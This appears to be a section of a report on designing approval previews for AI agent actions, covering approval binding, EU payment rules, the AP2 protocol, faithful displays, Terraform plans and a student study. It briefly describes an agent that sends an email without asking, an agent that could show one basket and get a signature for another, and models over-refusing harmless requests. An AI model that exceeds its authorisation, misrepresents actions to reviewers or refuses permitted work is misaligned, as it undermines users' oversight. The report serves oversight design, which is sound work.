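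The record should also show that a person made the decision. Biometric Update's article points out that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can press the approve button itself. For riskier requests, it recommends a step the agent can't perform, such as a fingerprint check or a tap on a passkey (a login key stored on the user's device).

### Dynamic linking in European payments

Banks in the European Union already have to bind many online payments to what the customer approved. This rule, called dynamic linking, is in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389. It is part of the requirements for strong customer authentication, which means checking a customer's identity with at least two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint.

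Under Article 5, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it. If malware on the payer's phone swaps the payee after the payer has approved the payment, the code no longer works. The bank must also protect the information displayed to the payer throughout the process, so the rule covers the preview as well as the payment.

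The regulation doesn't require a hash. Its preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), allows one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods, as long as they meet the security requirements.

Article 5 ties the code to the amount and the payee but not the date, so the code could remain valid if a payment like Sam's moved from 11 to 18 December after approval. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the list of payees. A batch that pays Ortega €1,500 and Lindqvist €200 has the same total and payees as one with the amounts reversed. A harness that ties approval to every argument would catch both changes.

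The EU is replacing the directive that Article 5 supplements. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on the new rules on 29 October 2026 and that Parliament still had to approve them. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), Parliament's vote was provisionally set for 14 December, and most provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. Until then, banks have to follow the existing rules.

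Dynamic linking ensures that the account number stays the same after approval, but it doesn't detect a number that was wrong from the start. A separate check compares the payee's name with the account number. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check for euro transfers since October 2025, and the new regulation would extend it to all credit transfers.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

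The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies binding to purchases by AI agents. Google launched it in September 2025. The company transferred it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body, on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. The alliance is using AP2 and a related framework from Mastercard as a starting point for its own specifications.

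A mandate in AP2 is a record with a digital signature. Anyone can compute a hash, but only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, so a mandate also shows who authorised the purchase. AP2's terms have changed since its launch, when PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* described separate mandates for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the current specification (version 0.2), has a Checkout Mandate for what the user is buying and a Payment Mandate for how the user pays.

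If the user is present, the merchant first signs the checkout, which contains the items and their prices. The shopping agent prepares the two mandates and ties both to this checkout with a hash. It then passes them to a "Trusted Surface", a screen that shows the user the purchase and obtains their signature. The merchant then recomputes the hash and completes the sale only if it matches.

AP2 doesn't allow a language model to run the Trusted Surface or do any of its processing. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, and an agent that controlled the screen could show one basket and obtain a signature for another. AP2 also requires ordinary code for every verification step, even if a merchant uses an AI agent to communicate.

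Someone who sees the hash of a simple purchase could hash thousands of likely baskets until one matched, and learn what the user bought. To prevent this, the AP2 specification requires merchants to use a type of signature that differs each time, so the signed checkout is impossible to guess. The random identifier in an approval record can serve the same purpose if the harness includes it in the text it hashes.

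If the user won't be present at the purchase, AP2 uses "open" mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of telling an agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent repeats the request as it understands it, and the user signs the conditions. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the user's conditions.

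The user has then approved a set of possible purchases without seeing the one the agent makes. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. It also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, because otherwise the agent could buy the shoes from several shops. The specification relies on the shopping agent to follow this rule, although it also treats the agent as a potential attacker. A shop can't tell on its own whether the agent has already bought from another, so the companies that handle the payment would have to catch a second purchase.

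### The same instruction with a different effect

A matching hash proves that the harness is about to run the approved instruction, but the effect also depends on things outside the instruction. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion of a folder called `old-reports` when it contains three files. Before the command runs, a colleague moves 40 more files into the folder. The command and folder name haven't changed, so the hash still matches and the agent deletes all 43 files.

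Prices and outside services can also change after approval. An order to buy shares "at the market price" can cost more by the time it reaches the exchange. A company can change what a function in its service does, so that the same request produces a different result. Making approvals expire sooner leaves less time for these changes but doesn't prevent them.

The binding can cover some of these changes. The harness can include a list of the folder's files in the context, or a price limit in the arguments. In AP2, the merchant signs a promise to fulfil the basket at the listed prices, so a later price rise doesn't affect the sale. Tools that save a plan of changes to a company's servers before applying it use a similar idea.

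The system that holds the data is usually the best place for the final check. If the harness checks the folder and then sends the delete command, a file can still arrive between the two steps. A database can prevent this by accepting a change only if the record still has the version number that the reviewer saw. It compares the number and makes the change in one step.

The context bound to an approval should contain only the facts that would change the reviewer's answer if they were different. If it contained everything, a new line in an unrelated log file would cancel the approval, and users would have to approve the same action again and again. In Biometric Update's example, an employee asks for access to a customer's dashboard, and before granting it, the system checks that she still works on that customer's account. If she has moved to other work, the request goes back for review.

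### How allow rules loosen the binding

Binding permits a single action, *v*, while an allow rule lets any action in a set *R* of matching actions run without a new request. The person who created the rule has often seen only one action in *R*.

OpenClaw's "Always allow" button can approve more than the command the user sees. It adds the program's full path to a list, and OpenClaw ignores the arguments when it checks later commands against that list. A user who clicks it for `git status`, a harmless command that lists changes to a project's files, also allows `git push --force`, which can overwrite colleagues' work. The dialog shows the whole command, so the user may reasonably think the permission covers only that command.

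Rules for programs that run code are even broader. An entry for `python3` permits almost anything a Python program can do. OpenClaw has an optional setting that still requires approval for code typed directly into a command, but a script in a file can run under the rule. The exact binding of files doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to runs that a person approved.

OpenClaw narrows its rules in some places. Some programs exist only to start other programs. For example, `nice` starts a program with a changed priority. If a user chooses to always allow a command that begins with `nice`, OpenClaw stores the path of the program that `nice` starts, since a rule for `nice` itself would cover every program it can start. If several commands are joined together, each one has to match a rule. Users can also set OpenClaw to ask every time, which overrides their saved rules. By default, however,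 it runs commands on the user's machine without prompts, so users have to change its settings to get approval requests.

A rule is safer if it limits the arguments as well as the tool. For example, the user could allow payments to Ortega's current account, up to $2,000 each, until the end of December. That would still permit ten payments of $1,999, so the rule also needs a limit on the total or on the number of payments. The harness must check these limits against the normalised value, because a rule for "Sam" could match Sam Lindqvist as well as Sam Ortega.

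Users also need a way to see what has run under a rule. For each entry in its list, OpenClaw stores the last command and the time of last use. If an agent runs a damaging command and then a harmless one with the same program, the entry shows only the harmless one. A full log of the actions each rule allowed would let the user find the damage and remove the rule.

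## Displaying the action without hiding or distorting it

The harness now holds an exact payment to Sam Ortega and a hash that ties the approval to it. The user sees only a preview that code generates from that payment. If the code cuts off a digit or hides a line, the user may approve a payment they misunderstand. The binding check will still pass, because the payment hasn't changed.

Let *D* be the function that turns a finished value *v* into what appears on the screen. The display fails when two different values, *v* and *w*, look the same, so that *D*(*v*) = *D*(*w*). Even a very careful reviewer then can't tell which one they are approving. This can't happen if *D* is injective, meaning that it never gives two inputs the same output. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) require trusted code to draw approval cards injectively, so that distinct actions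 appear as distinct cards.

The label "Sam Ortega (account ending 4471)" does not meet this standard. The user could notice an incorrect number ending in 4417, but a typing error in the fifth of the 20 digits would not change the preview. Four digits are enough to tell Ortega's own accounts apart, but the user needs a way to see the whole number to check it against an invoice.

A developer can find missing fields by changing one argument at a time and checking whether the preview changes. For the payment to Sam, that takes five tests. But a program that compares the previews will detect a change from a capital I to a lower-case l that many readers would miss, so *D* also has to make different values look different to a person.

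### "What you see is what you sign"

The same problem arose when people began to sign electronic documents. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* says that the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. It means being able to show that the text a signer read on the screen was authentic.

In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues object that "what you see is what you sign" can't be literally true. A signer signs the bits of a file but sees only one representation of them, and another program may display the same bits differently. The paper therefore restates the goal. The document displayed to the signer, *F*<sub>S</sub>(doc), must have the same meaning as the document displayed to anyone who verifies the signature, *F*<sub>V</sub>(doc), whenever and on whatever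 computer they do so. The two displays can look different, just as a blurry fax of an order is still valid if it is complete and unambiguous.

If both displays leave out the same clause, they satisfy this definition because they agree in meaning, but the signer has still signed something they never saw. *What You See Is What You Sign* (Scheibelhofer, 2001) covers this case with a rule that the viewer must display everything the user is about to sign, and otherwise reject the document or at least warn the user.

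Scheibelhofer proposes a restricted format with a trusted viewer. Word, PDF and HTML files mix content with instructions for displaying it, so a document can contain white text on a white background, or a macro (a small program inside the file) that shows different text on different days. He keeps the content in XML, a format for labelled data, and puts the layout in a separate file called a stylesheet. A trusted body signs the stylesheet to certify that it displays one type of document accurately on one type of device. For example, a ministry could issue the stylesheet for sales contracts, so that even a contract's writer couldn't influence how it looked. The viewer also runs filters, which can check that the device has the necessary characters and that the user understands the language.

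Scheibelhofer argues that no view shows a file "as it is", although some people would prefer one. Even ones and zeros are a representation that somebody chose, and hardly anyone could read them.

Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), in *Robust WYSIWYS*, are more pessimistic about the computer itself. They argue that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle because it is so hard to establish that the computer is working properly. Their method applies directly only to text in ASCII, a character set with English letters, digits and basic punctuation. Anything more elaborate would need a specially defined layout language. The restriction excludes most characters that could mislead a reader, but it also excludes legitimate ones, such as the ø in a payee's name, Sørensen.

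A tool call is easier to preview accurately than a contract, because its arguments are already separate, labelled values with no layout. A developer can follow Scheibelhofer by writing one fixed template for each tool and refusing any call that the template can't show in full.

### How a display loses information

Interfaces often cut long values to fit the screen. Cutting the end of a file path removes the file name, and cutting the middle may remove the folder that identifies the file. For example, `/clients/…/report.txt` could be any client's report. An interface should shorten its own labels and explanations before it shortens a value. If it still has to cut a value, it should state how many characters are missing and offer the full text.

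Collapsed panels are useful for background. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests an approval screen with a plain-language summary, a signal of how reversible the action is, buttons to approve, reject or modify it, and an expandable section for the agent's reasons. A reviewer can often decide without those reasons but needs to know the action's arguments. If an email has four recipients and the preview shows only one, the closed panel should at least read "3 more recipients".

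Text can also run off the screen, and one very long value can push the others out of sight. A preview can address both problems by giving important fields fixed positions, letting long values scroll inside their own boxes, and showing a count such as "212 more lines". Forcing reviewers to scroll through everything would prove only that the text had been displayed. Scheibelhofer considers making signers page through the whole document, but suggests it may be enough that they can, since a boss doesn't want to reread the same papers before every signature.

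Some losses come from single characters or codes inside a value:

| In the value | What can happen on the screen | Remedy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Invisible characters, such as a space with no width | Two different file names look the same | Show a visible marker in place of the character |
| Look-alike letters from different alphabets | A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" | Flag words that mix alphabets |
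| Characters that change text direction, used when Arabic or Hebrew appears beside English | Part of a name appears in a different order | Mark the character and confine its effect to its own field |
| Terminal control codes, which set colours and move the cursor | Part of the preview changes or disappears | Print the code as visible text |
| Markdown or HTML, which use ordinary symbols for formatting | Symbols vanish or turn into formatting | Escape the symbols so that they appear literally |

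Hidden characters often get into a value by accident. Text copied from a web page can include invisible spaces, and text copied from a log can include colour codes. Markdown uses double underscores for bold type, so a chat window may show the common Python filename `__init__.py` as "init" in bold followed by ".py", which is the name of a different file. A web page that treats `<draft>` as an HTML tag will show nothing in its place.

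Escaping replaces a special character with visible text that stands for it. The replacement must also be injective, meaning that different originals never look the same in the preview. If the preview shows a line break as `\n`, it must show a real backslash as `\\`. Otherwise, a name containing a line break would look the same as a name containing a backslash followed by the letter n.

If a preview flagged every letter outside ASCII, a Greek user's file names would have so many markers that they would be hard to read. Flagging only words that mix alphabets avoids this, but it misses words written entirely in look-alike letters. For payees and recipients, code can compare the exact characters of a name with the user's existing contacts and label the name as new if none match.

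### Different views for different actions

A list of labels and values doesn't suit every action, even when it keeps every character intact. Suppose an agent changes one line of a 400-line settings file so that the system keeps backups for 3 days instead of 30. A preview that prints the whole new file is complete, but few people would find the change. A diff shows only the removed and added lines, two in this case, next to each other. But it may leave out the heading that shows whether the line applies to the test system or the real one, which could be 60 lines further up. The reviewer needs to see the diff first and be able to open the surrounding file.

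For an email, the reviewer needs every recipient's full address, including blind copies, and the name of each attachment with a way to open it. If the body contains formatting, literal text isn't enough, and the reviewer should also see the formatted version that the recipient will see. This is the requirement of Lioy and colleagues, with the recipient in the verifier's place. For links, the reviewer should see both the visible words and the address, since the two can differ.

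For a command, OpenClaw's dialog already shows the arguments, the working folder and the resolved path of the program. The boundaries between arguments also matter, because if a preview joins them with spaces, `rm old notes.txt` could mean deleting one file called "old notes.txt" or two files called "old" and "notes.txt". Quotation marks around each argument, or a separate line for each, would show which is meant.

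Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *AgentClick*, built a review page around such differences. It is for agents that run in a terminal, a text-only window where reasoning, tool logs and proposed actions all appear in one stream. When the agent reaches an important step, it submits a proposal to AgentClick, which opens a suitable view in the user's browser:

- The email view shows the inbox, the full message and a draft reply that the user can edit or have rewritten paragraph by paragraph.
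- The plan view shows all the steps as cards before the agent starts, and the user can change, reorder or remove them.
- The code view shows the command, an explanation, a list of affected files and a diff. The user can open any file to see the change in context and approve some parts of it without the rest.
- The memory view lists what the agent has stored and lets the user review updates before the agent saves them.
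- The trajectory view shows the agent's past tool calls, including failed attempts.

Zhuang and colleagues demonstrate AgentClick with three walkthroughs. In the first, Claude Code had to plan how to train an image-recognition model. In the terminal, it asked which software framework to use without showing the later steps. AgentClick showed the whole plan, and the user added two instructions, including one to save the model every ten rounds of training. In the second, the user asked for a lighter tone with emoji in an email, and the agent used the same tone in its next reply. In the third, the user edited and approved an email on a phone while the agent ran on a server.

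The paper describes these as illustrations rather than a formal user study. They show that the page works and that people can make small corrections without typing instructions. They don't measure whether reviewers notice more errors or decide faster with AgentClick than in a terminal. Testing this would require giving people proposals with known mistakes in both interfaces.

### Clear signing in cryptocurrency wallets

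Cryptocurrency wallets need views for far more kinds of action than AgentClick's five. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that also runs programs called smart contracts. A user acts on it by signing a transaction with a wallet, an app or small device that holds a secret key. Each contract has its own functions, and a transaction encodes the function call as machine-readable data. People often sign this data without being able to read it, which is called blind signing. Bruikman (2026) writes in *Clear Signing*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, that blind signing has contributed to billions in losses.

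An early improvement made it easier to read messages that users sign outside a transaction. Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans note in *EIP 712* that wallets were showing these messages as an opaque string of digits and letters. Their standard encodes the data together with its structure, so a wallet can display named fields. In their example, a message has a sender called Cow, a recipient called Bob and the contents "Hello, Bob!". Two different messages must also never have the same encoding, a requirement that applies to the serialised text behind an approval's hash as well.

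Field names and types still aren't enough for a readable display. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, point out that a whole number could be a date, a percentage or an amount of money. Their standard, which is still a draft, adds a file called a descriptor that tells the wallet how to label and format each field. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* walks through the descriptor for Tether, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, with the ticker USDT. The process works like this:

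1. The wallet checks that the descriptor applies to the contract the user is about to call.
2. It finds the entry for the function in the transaction, here `transfer`, and shows its label, "Send".
3. It takes the amount, stored as 1000000, and divides it by 10<sup>6</sup> because the descriptor gives Tether six decimal places. The wallet shows "Amount 1 USDT".
4. It looks up the recipient's address in a trusted source of names and shows "To vitalik.eth".

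A wrong entry produces a display that looks as neat as a correct one. An example in ERC-7730 itself wrongly gives the currency DAI six decimal places and displays 1000000 as 1 DAI. DAI has 18 decimal places, so the correct amount is a trillionth of a DAI.

The standard also shows how hard it is to avoid the losses described earlier. It lets each device decide how to shorten addresses, and its example keeps only the first and last four characters of a 40-character address. A descriptor can also hide a field whatever its value. A safer option hides the field but checks its value against a list of allowed values. The wallet should raise an error if the value isn't listed, so the user misses only values that somebody has already judged unremarkable.

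Descriptors can also turn the fields into a sentence, such as "Send 100 USDT to vitalik.eth". This is easy to read, but readers can mistake part of a value for the wording around it. If the same method were used to preview an agent sending Anna a file called "notes to Sam", the preview would read "Send notes to Sam to Anna". Castillo and colleagues recommend also showing the fields separately or keeping them easy to access, but the standard permits a wallet to show the sentence alone.

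### Who vouches for the labels

Castillo and colleagues expect an application's developers to write the descriptors, because they usually know best what its functions do. But this means the people who made the contract also choose how it is described to users. Anyone can contribute a descriptor to the public registry, which the Ethereum Foundation has hosted since May 2026. Sourcify warns that being listed there doesn't mean a descriptor is "safe" or "approved".

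An early draft of *ERC-8176* noted that wallets had no way to verify who had reviewed a descriptor. The proposal lets an auditor or a wallet company sign a statement that a descriptor faithfully represents what the contract does. Each wallet's maker chooses which reviewers to trust, and the wallet should check whether they have withdrawn their statements. Users therefore rely on the maker to choose competent reviewers, and on the reviewers to have understood the contract. Even a faithfully described contract may be a bad one to use. The owners of some contracts can also replace the code behind a fixed address, and an old descriptor may then describe functions that have changed.

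For transactions without a descriptor, the standard recommends showing a label such as "Unknown function" next to the raw values. Cyfrin, a contributor to the standard, has written a separate fallback that shows a short fingerprint of the exact data. A user could compare fingerprints to check that two devices hold the same transaction, but could not tell from them what the transaction will do.

An AI agent's harness may copy the tool developer's names and descriptions straight into the preview. If a tool has an argument called "notify" that actually gives people access to a file, the preview will be wrong even though every value is correct. An organisation could review the labels for its most consequential tools, store its own version of them, and review them again whenever a tool changes.

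### Who draws the preview

Suppose the user's bank expects amounts in cents, but the harness's developer thought it expected dollars. The harness sends 1500 and shows the user "$1,500.00". The bank reads 1500 as $15.00. The preview can't reveal the mistake, because the code that displays the amount and the code that prepares the payment are based on the same wrong assumption. If the bank's own app asks the user to confirm a payment of $15.00, the error is obvious.

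A display is independent to the extent that it doesn't share code, data or hardware with whatever prepared the action. The bank's app shares none of these. A second program on the user's computer would have its own code, but it would share data if it read the same address book.

A preview is weakest when the agent fills it in itself. AgentClick connects to an agent through written instructions, without changing the agent's code. The agent submits the draft for review and, in the phone walkthrough, also sends the email after approval. The reviewer therefore depends on the agent to open the review page and to submit the same draft it will send. A harness could remove this dependence by filling AgentClick's views from the intercepted tool call.

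Kodathala and colleagues gave approval requests to 15 language models. The share of harmful requests the models caught rose from 30% to 98% when trusted code drew the card. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study had no human participants, so it provides little evidence of how many errors a tired employee would catch. It does support the narrower point that a reviewer can object only to information that appears on the card.

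In these experiments, showing the card on a second device made no measurable difference compared with showing it on a trusted display on the same machine. A second device should help mainly when the first machine can't be trusted to draw the card correctly, the situation that worried Josang and Alfayyadh. For this reason, Ledger, a wallet maker that started the work on ERC-7730, verifies the display on the signing device. A phone that only asks for a fingerprint doesn't provide the same protection. Kodathala and colleagues note that a passkey signs a request without displaying it, so the user still relies on whatever the web page shows.

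Independent displays also have drawbacks. Someone has to build a second set of views and update it whenever a tool changes. Small devices show less at a time, so a display that avoids one kind of error may cut off more values or spread them over several screens. In *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016) criticise online banks for making customers check the same information twice, which is inconvenient and makes the customer an unnecessary point of failure. They studied a scheme called "What You Enter Is What You Sign", in which the user types the critical information. With an agent, the user would have to enter Ortega's account number, which is one of the tasks they wanted to hand over.

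For most actions, having the harness draw the preview from the normalised call is a reasonable compromise. It takes the reviewer no extra time and removes the agent's influence over the text. A second device is easier to justify for a first payment to a new payee, where the loss may be permanent and the user has only a few fields to compare. Both displays should show those fields in the same order and format, so that the user can easily spot a mismatch such as $15.00 on one and $1,500.00 on the other.

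## Showing what an action will change

On 11 August 2020 three people at Citibank approved a payment on a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. They meant to pass on some interest to the lenders but accidentally sent out about $900 million of the bank's own money. The screen showed the settings they had chosen, but they had misunderstood what those settings would do, so a more accurate display, as described in the previous section, would not have helped them.

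The Second Circuit, a US appeals court, describes the events in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022). Citibank administered Revlon's $1.8 billion loan, collecting the company's payments and sending them to the lenders. One group of lenders was exchanging its share for a share in a new loan, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest built up so far. The principal, the sum borrowed, wasn't due for another three years.

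In Flexcube, the bank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The employees then had to direct the principal, about $894 million, to an internal "wash account", because Flexcube would send it out of the bank by default. According to the law firm Lowenstein, the user set the "PRINCIPAL" field to an internal account and told Flexcube to overwrite the default instruction. But to redirect the money, the user also had to select two other fields, "FRONT" and "FUND".

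Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required one employee to enter the transaction, another to verify it and a senior manager to give final approval. Flexcube also displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but without the amount. The interest was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning gave nobody a reason to stop.

Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but managers acting for other lenders refused to return more than $500 million. The loan was then trading at 20% to 30% of face value. A district court let the managers keep the money in February 2021. The Second Circuit overturned that judgment on 8 September 2022 and sent the case back, because the recipients had notice of the mistake and the lenders weren't yet entitled to repayment.

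To catch the error from the settings, a reviewer had to know how three fields worked together, but almost anyone could have caught it from a line such as "Leaving the bank: $900 million". Revlon had sent Citibank the money for the interest that afternoon, so software could also have compared that amount with the outgoing total and stopped the payment.

An effect preview shows what an action will change, rather than the command that causes the change. To produce one, software has to work out the effect before the action happens.

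### Diffs and dry runs

To preview a file edit, a harness can make the edit on a copy and show the reviewer a diff between the copy and the original. The diff doesn't show how other software will respond to the edit. If an agent cuts the backup retention period from 30 days to 3, as in the previous section, the reviewer can't tell from the diff that the backup program will delete 27 days of backups the next time it runs.

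In a dry run, a program reports what it would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -f` deletes files that the version-control program Git isn't tracking, and `git clean -n` only lists them. A harness can show the reviewer this list and run the real command after approval. The list comes from the actual folder, so it is accurate unless somebody adds or removes files before the real command runs.

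Other dry runs are less informative. With the `-n` option, the software build tool `make` prints the commands it would run, but the reviewer still has to work out what they do. Some dry runs skip steps such as checking permissions, so the real command can fail after a successful preview.

Programmers have to write the dry-run mode themselves. If they forget it in one part of a program, that part makes a real change during the preview. A harness can guard against this by running the preview under an account that can read data but not write it.

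### A deletion inside a transaction

A program can find out what a change to a database will do by making the change and then cancelling it. The database groups changes into transactions, each of which takes effect completely or not at all. Other users normally don't see the changes until the program commits the transaction. Before then, the program can roll it back, which restores the earlier data.

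Suppose an online shop has 52,300 customer accounts. The owner asks an agent to delete closed accounts that nobody has used for two years, and the agent proposes this command:

```
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login < '2024-12-04';
```

The agent has left the condition `AND status = 'closed'` out of the command. People easily overlook omissions, and this command has the right table and date and looks like any other clean-up command.

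The harness starts a transaction, runs the command, reads the number of deleted rows and rolls the transaction back. The count is 9,870, but it would have been 640 if the command had included the missing condition. An owner who remembers closing a few hundred accounts will reject the command.

An owner who wants to delete closed accounts but doesn't know how many there are might approve a preview that shows only the total, 9,870. A more useful preview would read "Deletes 9,870 of 52,300 accounts: 640 closed, 9,230 open". It should also list some of the accounts, because a count can look right when the command selects the wrong ones. For example, if the agent had confused closed accounts with paused ones, the command might have matched about 600 accounts, close to the correct 640.

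The count usually covers only the table named in the command. Some databases are set up to delete a customer's orders along with the account, and those orders don't appear in the count. The harness has to count rows in linked tables separately.

A rollback also can't undo effects outside the database. If a trigger (code that runs automatically when data changes) calls an outside service that emails each deleted customer, the preview itself could send 9,870 emails. The harness should run this kind of preview only on databases where somebody has checked what the triggers do.

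Keeping the transaction open until the owner decides would also keep the deleted rows locked, so those customers couldn't save changes to their accounts in the meantime. It's better to roll back immediately and run the command again after approval. The harness can store the identifiers of the affected rows with the approval and commit the second run only if it deletes exactly the same rows.

### Terraform's saved plan

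Terraform is HashiCorp's program for managing servers, networks and databases rented from cloud providers. Users write files that describe what should exist, and Terraform plans the changes that would produce it. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, planning changes no resources. A user can save the plan, and Terraform will later make only the changes listed in it. This follows the report's earlier rule of computing a value once, displaying it and running it.

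To make a plan, Terraform reads the existing resources and compares them with the user's files. It then lists every resource it would create, change, replace or destroy, and gives the totals. According to training notes from KodeKloud, the plan also marks the setting that forces a replacement. This is useful because changing one word in a file can require Terraform to destroy a database and create an empty one in its place, while a diff of the file would show only the changed word.

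Some values are missing from a Terraform plan. A new server's identifier appears as "(known after apply)" because the provider hasn't assigned it yet. Terraform also hides passwords and other secrets, so a reviewer may see that a password will change but can't check the new one. The plan lists changes to resources but not how they affect people, so the reviewer has to work out that replacing a server will take the company's website offline.

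HashiCorp calls a plan "speculative" if the user doesn't save it, meaning that it only describes what Terraform would do. If a team reviews a speculative plan on Monday and applies its configuration files on Tuesday, Terraform makes a new plan, which may be different, and normally prompts the user to approve it. Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for approval, according to *Command*, HashiCorp's reference page on applying plans. The team therefore has to review a saved plan before anyone gives Terraform the file.

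Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is out of date. It keeps a record of the resources it manages, called the state, and increases the state's serial number whenever it saves a new version. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the plan file includes this number. Terraform compares it with the latest state's number before applying the plan.

The serial number covers only Terraform's own record. If an engineer changes a server by hand on the provider's website after the plan is ready, the number stays the same and the plan still passes the check. A new plan would reveal the change. According to IBM's *New Feature*, Terraform has reported such changes during planning since version 0.15.4, whereas earlier versions updated the record without reporting them.

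The check can also reject a plan that is still correct, because the number rises even when an unrelated resource changes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for AI agents. In its example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and may be promoted. An audit update and a failed validation both give the snapshot a new version number, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. Checking the validation result would distinguish the two cases.

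### Simulated wallet transactions

Before a user signs an Ethereum transaction, some wallets simulate it on a temporary copy of the ledger and show how the user's balances would change. Clear signing, described in the previous section, shows which function the transaction calls. The simulation adds what that function would do if it ran at that moment, such as take 500 USDT and return 480 units of another currency.

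Other people's transactions may run first and change the price, so the user could receive only 470. A contract can also behave differently depending on the time, so a dishonest developer can write one that looks harmless in a simulation.

Some important effects don't change any balance. If a user gives a contract permission to withdraw money later, a preview that lists only balance changes shows nothing. The wallet therefore also has to show new permissions, including the maximum amount the contract could take.

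### Effects that software can't predict

A simulation on a small test copy can be misleading. If the online shop's test database had held only 50 accounts, the faulty deletion might have matched just nine of them, which wouldn't have worried anyone.

Even a plan based on live data can fail. In the forum thread *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user reports that a plan failed while Terraform was applying it, probably because Microsoft had changed its Azure cloud service. The user had tried to reread the plan, but Terraform would not display it because the state had changed. Keeping a copy of the plan's text lets a team check later what it approved.

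Later steps often depend on the results of earlier ones. If an agent has to find the cheapest flight and then book it, a reviewer can't preview the booking until the search finishes. The harness can run the search without approval, since searching changes nothing, and stop before the booking.

*SPECMEM* (2026) tests a similar rule in a system that saves time by running likely tool calls before confirming that they are needed. If such a call has an irreversible effect, the effect remains even if the system later rejects the call. In simulated streams of 400 calls, many of them unsafe to run early, the rule let the system run a call early only if the tool's label declared it safe. This necessarily prevented all the harm and still let about 214 calls per stream run early, but it delayed about 41 unsafe calls that the system had predicted correctly. A rule based on the system's confidence in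 its prediction reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it. The label-based rule depends on correct labels, because a tool wrongly labelled as safe would still run early.

Before an email is sent, software can expand a mailing list called "all-staff" to show that 1,140 people will get the message, which the sender may not have realised. But it can't calculate whether a supplier will take offence or a colleague will forward the message to a journalist. An AI model could guess, but the preview would have to label its prediction as a guess.

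### Where in a task to show a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied when people want an agent to stop and ask. They chose 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 students who answered a screening survey. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student used OpenClaw to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission.

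The version of OpenClaw in the study sent the email without showing it to the students first. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The ratings averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students objected to the agent sending the email without asking, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send it and still expected a chance to review it. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without authorisation even though it did the job well.

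The assignment check had the highest stakes, but students gave it the lowest rating for wanting approval. The agent only identified the right file, and the student could verify it before submitting anything. Creating a file caused more surprise. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file in their folder without telling them.

Asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 of 20 students chose better previews. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that a preview matters most "at the boundary between preparation and execution". For example, an agent can search notes and draft an email without interruption, then show the draft before sending it. They concede that previews add delay and complexity, and that previewing every step "may be infeasible" in long tasks where actions depend on earlier results.

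The students all did the tasks in the same order, so practice and novelty may have affected the ratings. Unlike the other tasks, the email task involved a message that reached another person, couldn't be recalled and reflected on the student, and the study can't show which of these differences mattered most. The students knew that the message went to a test account, and the researchers expect stronger reactions to a real email. None of the students tried a version with a preview, so the study shows that they wanted one, but not whether it would have helped them find mistakes.

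### Undo, checkpoints and delayed sending

A preview takes the reviewer's time even when the action is correct, while undoing an action takes time only when something has gone wrong. For changes that are easy to reverse, a good undo function is therefore often more useful than another approval request.

A checkpoint is a copy of the data made before an action, which lets the user go back if the action turns out badly. Delayed sending holds an action for a while so that the user can cancel it. For example, email programs with an "undo send" button wait a few seconds before sending a message, because they couldn't retrieve it once it had arrived.

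| Action | What an effect preview can show | Undo or checkpoint | Delay |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Editing a file | The changed lines | Works well if a copy exists | Rarely needed |
| Deleting database rows | The number of rows and examples | Works, but may affect newer data | Hide the rows first and erase them later |
| Replacing a cloud server | The resources to destroy and create | Restores the settings, but lost data needs a backup | Gives colleagues time to object |
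| Sending an email | The text and every recipient | Only a correction is possible | Works for a mistake noticed quickly |
| Paying a supplier | The payee, the total and the new balance | Depends on the recipient or the bank | Works until the bank sends the money |
| Sharing a confidential file | Who will gain access | Can remove access but not copies | Works until the first person opens it |

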